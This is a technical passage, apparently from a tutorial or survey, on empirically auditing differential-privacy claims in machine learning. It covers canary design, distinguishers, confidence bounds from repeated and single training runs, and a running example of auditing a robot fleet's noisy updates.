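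Text canaries can range from realistic writing to random strings. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma3 12B model on the Enron email collection and prompted the instruction-tuned version of the same model to write canaries that resembled the emails but were unique. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is, gradually makes the canaries more like random strings.

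Carlini and colleagues recommend unusual canaries for estimating the worst case and typical ones for something closer to the average case. The worst case is the relevant one when a sender is hiding data deliberately. Natural-looking canaries are still useful if the system might recognize and discard strange ones.

### Patterns planted in a gradient or an update

The Dirac canary is zero in every coordinate except one, where it equals the clipping norm C. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* compared it with a pattern that has the same value in every coordinate and with a random Gaussian pattern, all scaled to length C. The Dirac canary did slightly better. Moving the nonzero value to a new coordinate at each step made little difference.

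In theory, any pattern of length C gives the same mu. The small advantage is probably because the real gradients are spread over so many parameters that they hardly disturb any single coordinate.

But a single spike can miss faults elsewhere in the update. Suppose the software wrongly clips each of 50 layers separately to length C. A spike lies in one layer, so it is clipped to length C and produces the mu the operator claimed. If the auditor instead plants a pattern of length 10C spread evenly over all 50 layers, its clipped length is √50 × C, and mu is about seven times the claimed value.

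One canary pattern is not enough. To detect parameters that bypass the noise, the auditor needs spikes in many places, including small groups of parameters that are easy to forget. If σ is small, a spike may also exceed the largest value the quantizer can represent, and rounding then cuts it off.

An audit of a whole update should use both spikes and spread patterns.

### Optimized canaries

An auditor who sees only the final model can't plant patterns in updates, so the choice of examples matters much more. Two recent methods use an optimizer to design the examples.

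In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with 1,000 random training images. They include a random half when training a small network without privacy protection, then compare the network's loss on the included and excluded images. Next, they compute a metagradient, which traces back through the whole training run to find how each pixel affects the gap between the two losses. They adjust the pixels to widen the gap and repeat the process 500 times, with a new random half each time. The finished images look like random shapes and patterns.

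They tested the canaries on a larger network, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. Each audit used one training run and only the final model. At a claimed epsilon of 8, the empirical epsilon averaged over five runs was 0.73 for the new canaries, 0.41 for random images and 0.23 for mislabelled images. For a model pretrained on public images, the corresponding figures were 1.21, 0.69 and 0.63. At a claimed epsilon of 1, the new canaries gave no consistent advantage. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried many different numbers of guesses in each run and kept the highest result.

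Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, address a weakness of this approach, which is that canaries in the same run can disturb one another. Their method, IBIS, uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's score on one example would change if another example were missing. It works in three steps:

1. Select the 10,000 training images with the most influence on their own scores.
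2. From these, pick 1,000 one at a time, each with a high influence on its own score relative to the strongest influence from any image already picked.
3. Adjust the pixels to make the images easier to detect, with a penalty when two canaries have similar representations inside the network.

Each audit again used 1,000 canaries and only the final model from a single training run of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. At a claimed epsilon of 10, the empirical epsilon averaged 0.98 over 15 runs.

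| Canaries | Boglioni and colleagues, claimed epsilon 8 | Dagréou and colleagues, claimed epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Mislabelled images | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Metagradient | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Longest gradient | 0.97 | not tested |
| IBIS | not tested | 0.98 |

The difference between IBIS and metagradient canaries is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.38 for IBIS. At a claimed epsilon of 4 or less, none of the designs stood out. The main advantage of IBIS is speed, since crafting a set takes 1.2 hours, compared with 96 to 120 hours for the metagradient method on one Nvidia A100 processor. Metagradient canaries can, however, be reused for several models trained on the same data.

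A reviewer suggested the method in the "longest gradient" row to Boglioni and colleagues. It adjusts each image to produce the longest possible gradient in a stand-in model. This simple method outperformed the metagradient canaries on CIFAR-10 but did worse than them on two collections of simpler images, so an auditor has reason to try more than one design.

The best result from several canary designs is more likely to be high by luck than the result from a single design. *Canaries in the Bank* therefore divides the permitted 5% error among the five canaries it tests for each attack, leaving 1% for each.

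Even the best of these results is far below the claimed epsilon. For a fleet that exports its updates, the auditor will usually learn more from a planted update than from optimized data.

### How many canaries to plant

An audit with few canaries can't establish a large epsilon, even if the auditor guesses correctly about every canary. With δ = 0 and 95% confidence, ten correct guesses out of ten show only that epsilon is at least 1.05. If every guess is still correct, this lower bound rises to 3.5 with a hundred canaries, 5.8 with a thousand and 7.4 with five thousand. An audit with ten canaries therefore can't refute a claimed epsilon of 2, however bad the leak is.

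More canaries help most when the auditor can plant gradients and see every update. Steinke and colleagues increased the number of Dirac canaries per run from 10 to 5,000, giving each canary its own coordinate to keep it separate from the others. The bounds tightened throughout that range, though the gains diminished. At a claimed epsilon of 8, auditing with 5,000 canaries lowered the model's accuracy modestly, from 78% to 76%.

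When the canaries were planted images and the auditor had access to only the final model, increasing their number from 500 to 1,000 and then 10,000 did not steadily improve the audit. The reason may be that a model can't memorize that many odd examples at once. Adding ordinary training data weakened the audit with planted images, but not with planted gradients.

Part of the reason is that similar canaries interfere with each other. Including one changes the model's score on the other, and the distinguisher confuses them. Dagréou and colleagues measured how much a canary's effect on its own score varied with the other canaries present. Their penalty on similar representations cut this variation about tenfold. In models trained without privacy, the share of included canaries detected at a 5% false positive rate rose from 11% to 31%.

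The limit is stricter for whole updates, because canaries planted in the same update have to share its length C. If the auditor plants 1,000 separate patterns in one update and includes half of them, each included pattern has a length of about C/22. At σ = 1, its mu is 0.045 instead of 1, and the distinguisher is wrong 49% of the time. Planting one canary in each of 1,000 updates is much better, and a fleet of 1,000 robots produces that many updates in a day.

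Auditors who can train the model several times also have an intermediate option. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) inserts several random canaries in each run and compares these runs with runs that leave one canary out. Each run then yields several observations, while the two training sets still differ by only one canary.

The auditor should measure how much the canaries harm the model, however many are used. *Unmasking the Secret Code* compares the audited model with one fine-tuned without canaries. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* recommends planting canaries in the run that produces the deployed model, so that the audit covers that model. Planted updates do little harm at σ = 1, because the noise vector is already far longer than the canary.

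### The coin, and who may see it

The auditor should flip a separate fair coin to decide whether to insert each canary. A fixed schedule is risky. If the auditor inserts a canary every Monday and the robots do different work on Mondays, the distinguisher may detect the change in work instead of the canary, and the audit will overstate the leak. Independent flips also prevent the outcome for one canary from revealing the next.

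The audited system must not have access to the coin flips that decide which updates carry a canary. With access, it can add extra noise to those updates and hide data in the rest. It could also make the test overstate the leakage by copying each coin flip into a spare part of the file. The distinguisher would then be right every time, even if the canary had no visible effect. The canary patterns must also stay secret, because a system with access to them can subtract them.

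This is fairly easy to arrange for planted updates. The system outputs its finished update, and a separate device that the auditor controls adds either the canary or a vector of zeros before clipping. Using zeros keeps the file size and the processing steps the same in both cases. The clipping and noise code should receive only the sum. Before the run, the auditor can give the operator a cryptographic hash of the coins and patterns, and reveal both afterwards to prove that nobody changed them.

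Canaries planted as training data are harder to hide from the system, because it has to read them. A mislabelled demonstration or a string of random digits may be easy to recognize, so an audit of a system that might cheat shouldn't depend on such canaries alone.

### Signs of a bad canary

**Clipping can remove the canary's signal.** The auditor should record the canary's length along its own pattern after clipping and before noise. For a planted update, this length should be close to the clipping threshold C. A planted example may fall short because its gradient is small, or because it loses most of its length when the software clips it together with other data. Designing the canary with clipping in mind helps. When Dagréou and colleagues included clipping in the optimization, the average empirical epsilon rose from 0.72 to 0.98 at a claimed epsilon of 10.

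Extra copies of an included canary add privacy units and can make a sound system look faulty. A copy in the real training data can make a faulty system look sound, because the model learns the canary even when the coin flip excludes it. Searching the data for exact and near copies before the run catches both problems.

If a canary resembles real data, those data can affect its score. When the scores of excluded canaries vary more than the noise predicts, real data are probably contributing to them. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* avoided this problem by crafting images whose gradients were nearly at right angles to the average gradient of similar data. The researchers estimated that average from separate examples because using the private training batch would have broken the rules of the test.

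Data cleaning may drop a mislabelled or repeated canary, and a server may reject a canary update that looks unusual. Including the canary then makes no difference, so the audit reports an epsilon near zero. *OptiFluence*, a 2026 paper on optimizing canaries, warns that hard-to-detect canaries may give a false sense of security.

The best way to check a canary is a trial run without noise, where a good canary should be almost impossible to miss. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* trained 2,000 models with clipping but no noise, half of them with a planted image. At a clipping norm of 10, the empirical epsilon was 41, close to the maximum of 44 measurable with 2,000 models. If the distinguisher performs poorly even without noise, the auditor should replace the canary or the distinguisher before testing the operator's claim.

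## Building the distinguisher and auditing with repeated runs

A distinguisher reduces each output to a single score and guesses that the canary was included when the score passes a threshold. Two audits with the same canary can give very different results, depending on how the auditor computes the score and turns the distinguisher's errors into a bound.

### Scoring a canary

If the auditor sees only the final model, the simplest score is the model's loss on the canary. But an auditor who uses the same threshold for every canary will mistake some easy canaries for ones included in training.

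To correct for this, the auditor trains reference models on similar data, some with the canary and some without, and records the canary's loss in each. The auditor then guesses whether the audited model was trained on the canary by checking which group its loss on the canary fits better. This works well but requires training many models.

A correction that takes less compute is to learn a separate threshold for each example by quantile regression, as Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025) did in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*. They trained one additional network on images that were not in the audited model's training data. For any image, this network predicts the mean and spread of the scores that the audited model gives to similar images it was not trained on. The auditor can then use these predictions to convert a canary's score into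 a percentile. A canary at the 99th percentile fits the audited model much better than an image outside the training data should.

In single-run audits of an image classifier trained on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, this raised the average empirical epsilon from 0.16 to 0.21. With 20,000 training images, all of them canaries, it rose from 0.055 to 0.146. In one of the smaller settings, it fell from 0.30 to 0.28. The bounds remain low despite the large relative gains.

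An auditor who sees the updates can score an update by its dot product with the planted pattern. If the canary is a training example, the pattern is that example's clipped gradient, which the auditor has to compute from the model as it stood at that step.

### The best possible test

For any output, the likelihood ratio is its probability with the canary divided by its probability without it. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, guessing "included" whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold gives the lowest false negative rate possible for its false positive rate. Guessing "included" for an output adds some correct detections and some false alarms, so the best rule starts with the outputs that add the most detections per false alarm, which are those with the highest ratios.

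With Gaussian noise the auditor can compute the ratio exactly. If the score is the dot product in units of the noise, as before, then

ln(likelihood ratio) = mu × score − mu²/2.

The likelihood ratio increases with the dot product, so ranking outputs by either one gives the same order. No distinguisher can therefore do better than the dot product on this canary.

This holds if the auditor knows the noise distribution and the rest of the update hardly affects the score. Both conditions are met in the running example of a million parameters at σ = 1. The robot's own update has length at most C, so it contributes only about C/1000 along a random pattern, while the noise has size C. If the quantizer's steps are coarse compared with the noise, the auditor should compute the ratio from the probabilities of the rounded values.

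Computing the exact likelihood ratio for a final model is not feasible, because the auditor would have to average over every noise draw and every choice of training batch in the run. Auditors use loss, reference models or quantile regression as substitutes, so a low bound may only mean that the substitute is poor.

The test is also only the best one for someone with the auditor's knowledge, and an accomplice who knows the noise can do better.

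### Counting errors over repeated runs

The classical audit runs the system many times, with and without one canary.

1. Choose the canary, score and threshold on trial runs, then discard those runs.

2. Run the system n times with the canary and n times without it, with fresh randomness each time.

3. Count the false positives in the runs without the canary and the false negatives in the runs with it.

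4. Replace each observed rate with its upper Clopper-Pearson limit. For 95% confidence overall, each limit gets half of the permitted 5% error. It is the highest true error rate at which the auditor would still see so few errors with a probability of 2.5%. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so it also works for small counts.

5. Put the two limits, FPR and FNR, into the same formula as for the digit picture: epsilon ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR). Then swap them and keep the larger result.

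The formula comes from applying the definition of differential privacy to the set of outputs for which the distinguisher guesses "excluded". The output falls in this set with probability 1 − FPR when the canary is excluded and FNR when it is included. The definition therefore requires 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × FNR + δ, and solving for ε gives the bound.

After n error-free trials of each kind, the upper limit on each error rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, so the largest ε the audit can establish is about ln(n/3.7). This gives 3.3 for 100 trials, 5.6 for 1,000 and 7.9 for 10,000. Refuting the running example's claim of ε = 4.38 this way takes about 300 error-free trials of each kind.

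Real distinguishers make errors. Suppose the noise in the running example is half of what the operator claims, so σ is 0.5 and mu is 2. The auditor plants a canary in 1,000 updates, leaves it out of another 1,000, and gets 159 false positives and 159 false negatives. The upper confidence limit on each error rate is 18.3%, so the lower bound on epsilon is ln(0.817/0.183), or about 1.5. This is below the claimed epsilon of 4.38, so the audit doesn't refute the claim, even though the true epsilon is 10.

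More trials at this threshold wouldn't help, because even exact error rates would give a bound of only 1.7. The auditor needs a stricter threshold. At 3.5 noise standard deviations above the mean for excluded canaries, the false positive rate is 0.023%, and the exact rates would give a bound of 5.7. But false positives are so rare at that threshold that even with 10,000 trials of each kind, the auditor would refute the claim only about half the time.

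### The early audits

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) applied this procedure to private training. The researchers first planted ordinary poisoned images and found that clipping suppressed their effect almost completely. Even without noise, the bound on a dataset of clothing images was at most 0.11. Their alternative, ClipBKD, plants a point along the direction where the training data vary least, so that even a clipped gradient stands out.

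Each audit trained 500 models with the poisoned point and 500 without it to choose a threshold, then another 500 of each to compute a lower bound on epsilon at 99% confidence. With this many models, the highest possible bound was 4.54. For a small network trained on shopping records at a claimed epsilon of 4, ClipBKD gave a bound of 0.46, while an earlier membership-inference attack gave 0.04. Some audits inserted up to eight copies of the point and divided the resulting bound by the number of copies, as group privacy requires.

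A low result like 0.46 could mean that the proof was too pessimistic or that the attack was too weak. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) tested this by giving the attacker increasing power over a model trained on handwritten digits at a claimed epsilon of 2. When the attacker saw only the final model, the measured lower bound on epsilon was much lower than 2. It reached 2 when the attacker could choose the whole dataset, plant gradients and see every update. The proof was therefore tight, and the weaker audits had understated what a stronger attacker could learn. The strongest attacker is the relevant one for a robot fleet that might hide data.

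The audit of the digit classifier with a claimed epsilon of 0.21 showed that the method could also find bugs. Tramèr and colleagues trained far more models than they needed to refute the claim. They estimated that 1,000 would have been enough to do so at 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics processor. They also recommend checking that the summed gradient of a batch is no longer than the batch size times the claimed sensitivity. This check needs no statistics, and the faulty code failed it.

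### Fitting mu

The general formula allows for any kind of noise, which is why it needs so many trials. If the operator claims Gaussian noise, the auditor can use the shape of the normal distribution. The two error limits then give

mu ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

With the 159 errors of each kind, both terms have a size of 0.90, so mu is at least 1.81. If σ were 1, mu could be at most 1, so this result refutes the claim that σ = 1. The same counts imply that σ is at most 0.55. At δ = 0.00001, a mu of 1.81 corresponds to an epsilon of 8.8, compared with 1.5 from the general formula.

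An auditor can refute the operator's claim without assuming anything about the real noise, because the claim itself implies that mu is at most 1. Converting mu to an epsilon of 8.8, however, requires assuming that the noise is Gaussian, because the conversion extrapolates from common outputs to rare ones.

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* introduced this method in 2023. In a test with a worst-case dataset, it gave a tight estimate from about 1,000 observations, while the general formula needed 100 million. Two training runs were enough because each training step supplies its own observations. At a claimed epsilon of 8, a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 gave an average bound of 5.80 with Clopper-Pearson limits and 3.63 with the general formula. A Bayesian interval gave an average of 7.09, but such intervals give higher values and express uncertainty in a different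 way.

The method also detected a faulty noise generator that the general formula missed. The generator could produce only 100 different noise vectors. But an audit of single steps can't detect an error in how the program selects its training batches. If the program draws those batches at random, the error rates for the whole run don't follow the Gaussian formula exactly, and the auditor needs a numerically computed curve instead.

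### How many guesses expose weak noise

The running example allows an even simpler test, in which the auditor flips a fair coin for each canary and counts the wrong guesses of both kinds together. If σ is 1, no distinguisher can have an error rate below 30.9%. Xiang and colleagues prove that when the errors are independent, a system that meets this claim produces at least as many errors as it would if each guess had exactly a 30.9% chance of being wrong, so too few errors refute the claim.

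If the noise is half of what the operator claims, the error rate falls to 15.9%. With 80 guesses, the auditor can reject the claim if 17 or fewer are wrong. A system with the claimed noise would fail this test 3.8% of the time, and one with half the noise would pass 7.5% of the time. With 90 guesses and a cutoff of 20 errors, both rates fall below 5%.

Noise that is only 10% too low is much harder to detect, because the error rate falls only from 30.9% to 28.9%. With 6,000 guesses and a cutoff of 1,791 errors, a correct system fails about 5% of the time and the faulty one passes about 6%.

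The table gives the approximate number of guesses at which both of the audit's error rates are about 5%. The auditor can reduce these numbers by adding either a pattern or its opposite, which doubles mu.

| Real σ (claimed: 1) | Error rate, canary in or out | Guesses | Error rate, pattern or opposite | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28.9% | 6,100 | 13.3% | 2,100 |
| 0.8 | 26.6% | 1,200 | 10.6% | 440 |
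| 0.5 | 15.9% | 90 | 2.3% | 50 |

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each export one update a day supplies 6,000 guesses in six days. The auditor can be much faster on a test bench, because repeating the audit only requires rerunning the clipping, noise and rounding, without retraining anything. Cebere and colleagues save time in a similar way by testing the components of privacy libraries separately.

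Keeping the scores instead of reducing them to guesses also reduces the number of updates needed. Detecting noise that is 10% too low takes about 4,000 updates instead of 6,100 when mu is estimated as the difference between the average scores divided by their spread.

If the auditor trusts the value of C, they can measure the size of the noise from a single file. A million coordinates are enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 0.1%, and the robot's own update is too small to affect the result. But this measurement can't show whether the clipping works or whether the noise is unpredictable, so the auditor still needs canaries to test the clipping.

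### Choosing the best result after seeing the data

The stated confidence holds only if the auditor chose the canary and threshold without looking at the scores that produce the bound. Suppose a system leaks exactly as much as its claim allows, and an auditor tests 20 canaries, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, at least one will wrongly refute the claim 64% of the time.

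Trying many thresholds on the same scores has a weaker version of the same effect, because neighbouring thresholds give similar results. With Gaussian noise, every threshold should in theory give the same mu, but this is true only of the exact error rates. Observed rates scatter around them, and the threshold with the highest bound is usually one where chance raised the bound. Some researchers wrongly inferred from the theory that the choice of threshold was harmless.

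Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues measured the effect in simulated audits with a known mu (*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, 2026). They ran 10,000 audits per setting, each at 95% confidence, and reported the bound from the best threshold each time. Collecting more data made the problem worse. With a true mu of 1, the bound was too high in 9% of audits with 1,000 samples of each kind and in 16.4% with 10,000. The highest rate was 19.4%, for a mu of 2 and 10,000 samples.

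They also recomputed published audits. For the white-box audit in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, which had acknowledged that its bounds were technically invalid for this reason, the results were:

| Claimed epsilon | Best threshold, uncorrected | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |

Some of the drop comes from the corrections, which are stricter than necessary. In the simulations, the valid methods overstated mu in fewer than 1% of audits, although 5% would have been acceptable. The uncorrected figures are still useful as estimates, but an auditor shouldn't use one to accuse an operator.

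Several methods are valid:

- Fix the threshold in advance. For a planted update this costs nothing, because the best threshold for equal error rates is a dot product halfway between the two expected values. That point stays the same when the noise is weaker than claimed.
- Choose on one set of runs and compute the bound on another, as D'Silva and colleagues did for each of their graph statistics.
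- List m thresholds or canaries in advance and divide the permitted error by m.
- Split the scores into five parts, choose the threshold on one part and compute the bound on the other four at 99% confidence. Repeat this for each part and report the highest of the five bounds.

Dorseuil and colleagues recommend the five-part split as a default, and it raised the bounds of Jagielski and colleagues by up to 40%. The auditor also has to choose among these methods before seeing the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds is another form of selection. The 2020 audit, for example, set its thresholds on separate models but then reported the best result from four different numbers of poisoned copies, which strictly requires a correction too.

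### Auditing a Rényi claim

Operators who state their privacy as rho, or in the closely related form called Rényi differential privacy, limit an average over all outputs, which a single pair of error rates doesn't measure directly. The Rényi divergence of order a is

D = ln(average of the likelihood ratio to the power a) / (a − 1),

with the average taken over outputs without the canary. Higher orders give more weight to the most revealing outputs. For Gaussian noise, D is a × mu²/2, so at order 2 the running example has a D of 1. A claimed rho limits D to a × rho at every order, so an auditor who finds a larger D has refuted the claim.

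Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, estimate D without choosing a threshold. They train a model 500 times with a blank image as the canary and 500 times without it, and record the loss on the canary each time. They then use a small neural network to search for the function of the loss that maximizes an expression whose highest possible value gives the divergence.

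With noise set for a mu of 1, the new method's estimates at order 2 were 0.87 for handwritten digits and 0.95 for CIFAR-10, close to the theoretical value of 1. The best earlier black-box method gave 0.44 and 0.46. For a much leakier model, with a theoretical value of 10, the new method gave 2.7 and 2.8, while the earlier one gave 5.3 and 6.6. The new method is therefore more useful for testing strong privacy claims than for measuring large leaks.

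An auditor should treat these figures as estimates. Kim and colleagues' simplest confidence bound subtracts ln(20)/(a − 1) from the estimate at 95% confidence. At order a = 2 that is 3.0, more than any of their estimates at this order. They also prove a bound that tightens with more runs, but only up to an unspecified constant. The earlier method's figures already include an allowance for sampling error, so part of the improvement may come from leaving it out.

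Their analysis also shows why the audit can't produce an upper confidence limit on the divergence. Unlike a lower limit, an upper limit requires assumptions about the outputs, because an output too rare to appear in any of the runs can still dominate the average.

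## Auditing with a single run

Repeating a training run hundreds of times is impractical when one run is expensive. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues showed that an auditor can instead use many canaries in one run, flipping a separate coin to decide whether to include each one. Earlier researchers had also tested several canaries per run, but they had to assume that the guesses were independent, and canaries that share a model can easily break that assumption.

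### The procedure

1. Choose m canaries, a way to score them, and the number of guesses r. Split r into a number of "included" guesses and a number of "excluded" guesses.

2. Flip a fair coin for each canary to decide whether it goes in.

3. Run the system once, with the included canaries and all the ordinary data.

4. Give each canary a score that tends to be higher when the run included it.

5. Guess "included" for the canaries with the highest scores and "excluded" for those with the lowest. Abstain on the rest.

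6. Compare the guesses with the coins and count the correct ones, v.

7. Find the largest epsilon at which v or more correct guesses would have a probability of at most 5%. This is the lower bound at 95% confidence.

Abstaining helps because a canary with a middling score is close to a coin toss, and guessing on it only lowers the accuracy.

An auditor who sees every update can add up the canary's dot-product scores over all training steps. An auditor who sees only the final model uses how much the canary's loss fell during training as the score.

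If the privacy unit is a training example, one run can hold thousands of canaries, each clipped separately to the full length C. If the unit is a whole update, the auditor plants one canary per update and treats a longer period of operation as the run, so 1,000 robots each sending one update a day supply 10,000 coin flips in ten days. Each coin changes only one update, so the audit tests the epsilon of a single update. The theorem below still applies if the exported updates influence later training, because that influence is further processing of an output that already contains the noise.

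### Why the guesses can share a run

Steinke and colleagues prove that if a program satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0), the number of correct guesses is stochastically dominated by

Binomial(r, e^ε/(e^ε + 1)).

This means the auditor is never more likely to reach a given number of correct guesses than someone who makes r independent guesses, each correct with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). When delta is nonzero, the theorem adds a small term to this bound.

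The proof applies Bayes' rule to one coin at a time. Before the run, the odds that the first canary is included are 1 to 1. If ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), differential privacy makes any given output at most three times as likely with the canary as without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio, so the odds after seeing the output are at most 3 to 1. A guess of "included" is therefore right with probability at most 3/4, and the same holds for "excluded".

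Suppose the auditor learns how the first coin landed. The second coin was flipped independently, so its odds before the run are still 1 to 1. The second canary is also a single privacy unit, so the output is again at most three times as likely with it as without it. The auditor's guess about the second canary is therefore right with probability at most 3/4, whatever the first coin showed. The same argument applies to every later coin.

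Each guess therefore has at most a 3/4 chance of being right, however the earlier guesses turned out. The guesses can depend on each other in complicated ways, because the proof only requires the coins to be independent. The proof also changes only one canary at a time, so it avoids the looser bound from group privacy, which would allow a factor of e^(1000ε) between a run with all 1,000 canaries and a run with none.

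The theorem can't be improved for pure privacy, because randomized response applied to each coin separately gives exactly this binomial distribution.

### How many correct guesses refute a claim

Suppose an auditor guesses on all 1,000 canaries and gets 750 right, with δ = 0. An accuracy of exactly 75% would correspond to an epsilon of 1.10. But luck may have raised the count, so the auditor needs the lowest true accuracy at which 750 or more correct guesses would still occur 5% of the time. That accuracy is about 72.7%, which gives

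ε ≥ ln(0.727/0.273), or about 0.98.

The audit refutes a claim of ε = 0.5 but not a claim of ε = 1.

By the same calculation, 100 correct guesses out of 100 give a bound of only about 3.5, even if the program publishes every coin. The lowest accuracy consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the hundredth root of 0.05, or 97.0%. The audit has too few canaries to distinguish a complete leak from 97% accuracy.

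Refuting a large claimed epsilon takes far more canaries. Refuting ε = 4.38, the value for the running example, takes at least 241 guesses without an error, and refuting ε = 8 takes nearly 9,000. Before running an audit, the auditor should compute the lower bound on epsilon that a perfect score would give. If that bound is below the claimed epsilon, the audit can't refute the claim, so passing it is not evidence that the claim is true.

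### What delta costs

With a nonzero delta, a few outputs may break the e^ε limit. The proof gives each canary a probability of at most 2δ of falling into this group, which allows up to 2mδ extra correct guesses on average. The full statement is

Pr[v or more correct] ≤ f(v) + 2mδ × the largest value of (f(v − i) − f(v))/i,

where i runs from 1 to m, and f(v) is the probability that the binomial variable is at least v.

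In the running example, the operator claims σ = 1, which means ε = 4.38 at δ = 0.00001, but the real noise is half as large. The auditor plants canaries in 10,000 updates and guesses only on the 500 highest and 500 lowest scores. About five of these 1,000 guesses will be wrong.

If the claim were true, guesses could be right at most 98.8% of the time, so about 12 errors would be normal. The binomial probability of five or fewer errors is 1.6%, and the delta term raises it to about 3.2%. This is below 5%, so the audit refutes the claim, with a bound of about 4.5. But six errors would have been slightly too many to refute it, and an audit of a system with this fault produces five or fewer errors only about 60% of the time.

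The bound can also stay well below the true epsilon when the noise is exactly as claimed. Steinke and colleagues calculated an example with 100,000 canaries and mu = 1, which again corresponds to an epsilon of 4.38. Guessing on more canaries lowered the accuracy, and guessing on fewer increased the statistical uncertainty. The best compromise was 1,510 guesses with 1,439 correct, which gave a bound of 2.68.

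The nonzero δ accounts for only a small part of this gap, since the same guesses would give about 2.8 with δ = 0. Most of it comes from describing Gaussian noise by a single pair of ε and δ.

The delta term is needed because of programs like one that Steinke and colleagues constructed. In one run out of 20, the program answers more accurately than the e^ε limit allows, and in the other 19 it stays within the limit. In this example, it could reveal an extra 1.3% of the guessed coins in the unusual run, or about 1,300 times δ, and still satisfy the claim on average. An audit at 95% confidence has to allow for such a program, however unlikely it is in practice.

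The number of guesses must not depend on which guesses turn out to be correct. The proof for δ = 0 holds for every possible output, so the auditor may look at the scores before deciding how many guesses to make. When δ > 0, the simple formula requires the auditor to limit the number of guesses in advance. In either case, trying several values of r and reporting the highest bound makes the stated confidence too high.

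### The 2023 results

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a Wide ResNet that they trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. The white-box audit with 5,000 Dirac canaries gave these bounds:

| Theoretical epsilon | Bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

These bounds are slightly too high for their stated 95% confidence, because the researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result. The number of training steps made no significant difference when they adjusted the noise to keep the theoretical epsilon the same.

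With 5,000 canaries, the audit can establish a lower bound on epsilon of at most 7.4, so it could not have refuted the claimed epsilon of 8, however much the model leaked.

The black-box results, from planted images, were weaker. Steinke and colleagues suggest that the theoretical epsilon may be too pessimistic for someone who never sees the updates, or that better attacks may find more leakage. The optimized canaries of 2025 and 2026 partly support the second explanation, although their bounds also stayed far below the claimed values.

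Single-run audits became standard because they take little compute, not because their bounds are tight. Fitting mu had already given much higher bounds from two training runs.

### Using the whole trade-off curve

A trade-off curve gives the lowest possible false negative rate at each false positive rate. An epsilon and delta describe this curve only roughly. In the running example, ε = 4.38 would allow guesses with 98.8% accuracy, but Gaussian noise at σ = 1 limits accuracy to 69.1%, so an auditor who tests only the epsilon ignores most of what the operator has claimed.

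*Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) therefore tests a complete curve. The auditor calculates how many correct guesses a program with that curve could plausibly produce, and rejects the curve if the actual count is higher. Repeating this for a family of curves, such as those for Gaussian noise with different values of mu, gives the strongest privacy claim the auditor can reject. The auditor then converts the corresponding curve into an epsilon at the chosen delta.

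*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with the 2023 one on the same kind of image classifier. At a theoretical epsilon of 8, the bound rose from 3.3 to 4.7.

The method still allows for dependence between guesses. As with fitting mu, the auditor can reject the operator's own curve without assuming anything about the real noise, but reporting an epsilon of 4.7 assumes that the real curve belongs to the family the auditor tested. Even then, the bound stays below the true value. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) studied how much any auditor can learn from guesses in a single run.

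### The audit as a noisy channel

The channel model of Xiang and colleagues, in which each canary's coin is one bit, also gives an audit method with three steps:

1. Take the claimed trade-off curve and calculate the mutual information between a coin and its guess at every point on it. The highest value is the most that a guess can reveal under the claim.

2. Convert this limit into a minimum error rate e by setting 1 − h(e) equal to it.

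3. Count the wrong guesses. If there are fewer than this minimum error rate makes plausible, reject the claim.

For the running example, this gives the 0.11 bits and the 30.9% error rate calculated earlier. Suppose the noise is correct and the auditor makes 309 errors in 1,000 guesses, without abstaining. The upper confidence limit on the error rate is then 33.4%. Under the 2023 theorem, that limit implies an epsilon of at least 0.7. Under the Gaussian curve, it implies a mu of at least 0.86, which corresponds to an epsilon of 3.7, not far below the true 4.38.

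This gain depends on the errors being independent. If one wrong guess makes others more likely, 1,000 guesses provide less evidence than 1,000 separate trials, and the confidence limit no longer holds. The auditor also can't abstain from some guesses, because choosing which to keep by comparing their scores makes the remaining guesses dependent.

Xiang and colleagues also work out when a single run can replace many. The program must draw at least as many independent noise values as there are canaries, and there must be enough canaries for the error rate to settle near its average. An update with a million parameters has room for thousands of canaries in separate coordinates, as long as each can have its full length. A program that publishes ten noisy averages has room for too few, so the auditor has to run it repeatedly.

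If canaries interfere, so that the guess about one also depends on the coin flips for others, the error rate can't reach its theoretical minimum and the bound stays too low. The errors may also be correlated, which makes the observed error rate less certain.

In a test with a batch-size error like the one in the digit classifier, the method refuted the privacy claim at every privacy level Xiang and colleagues tried, while the 2023 method did so only when the claimed epsilon was small.

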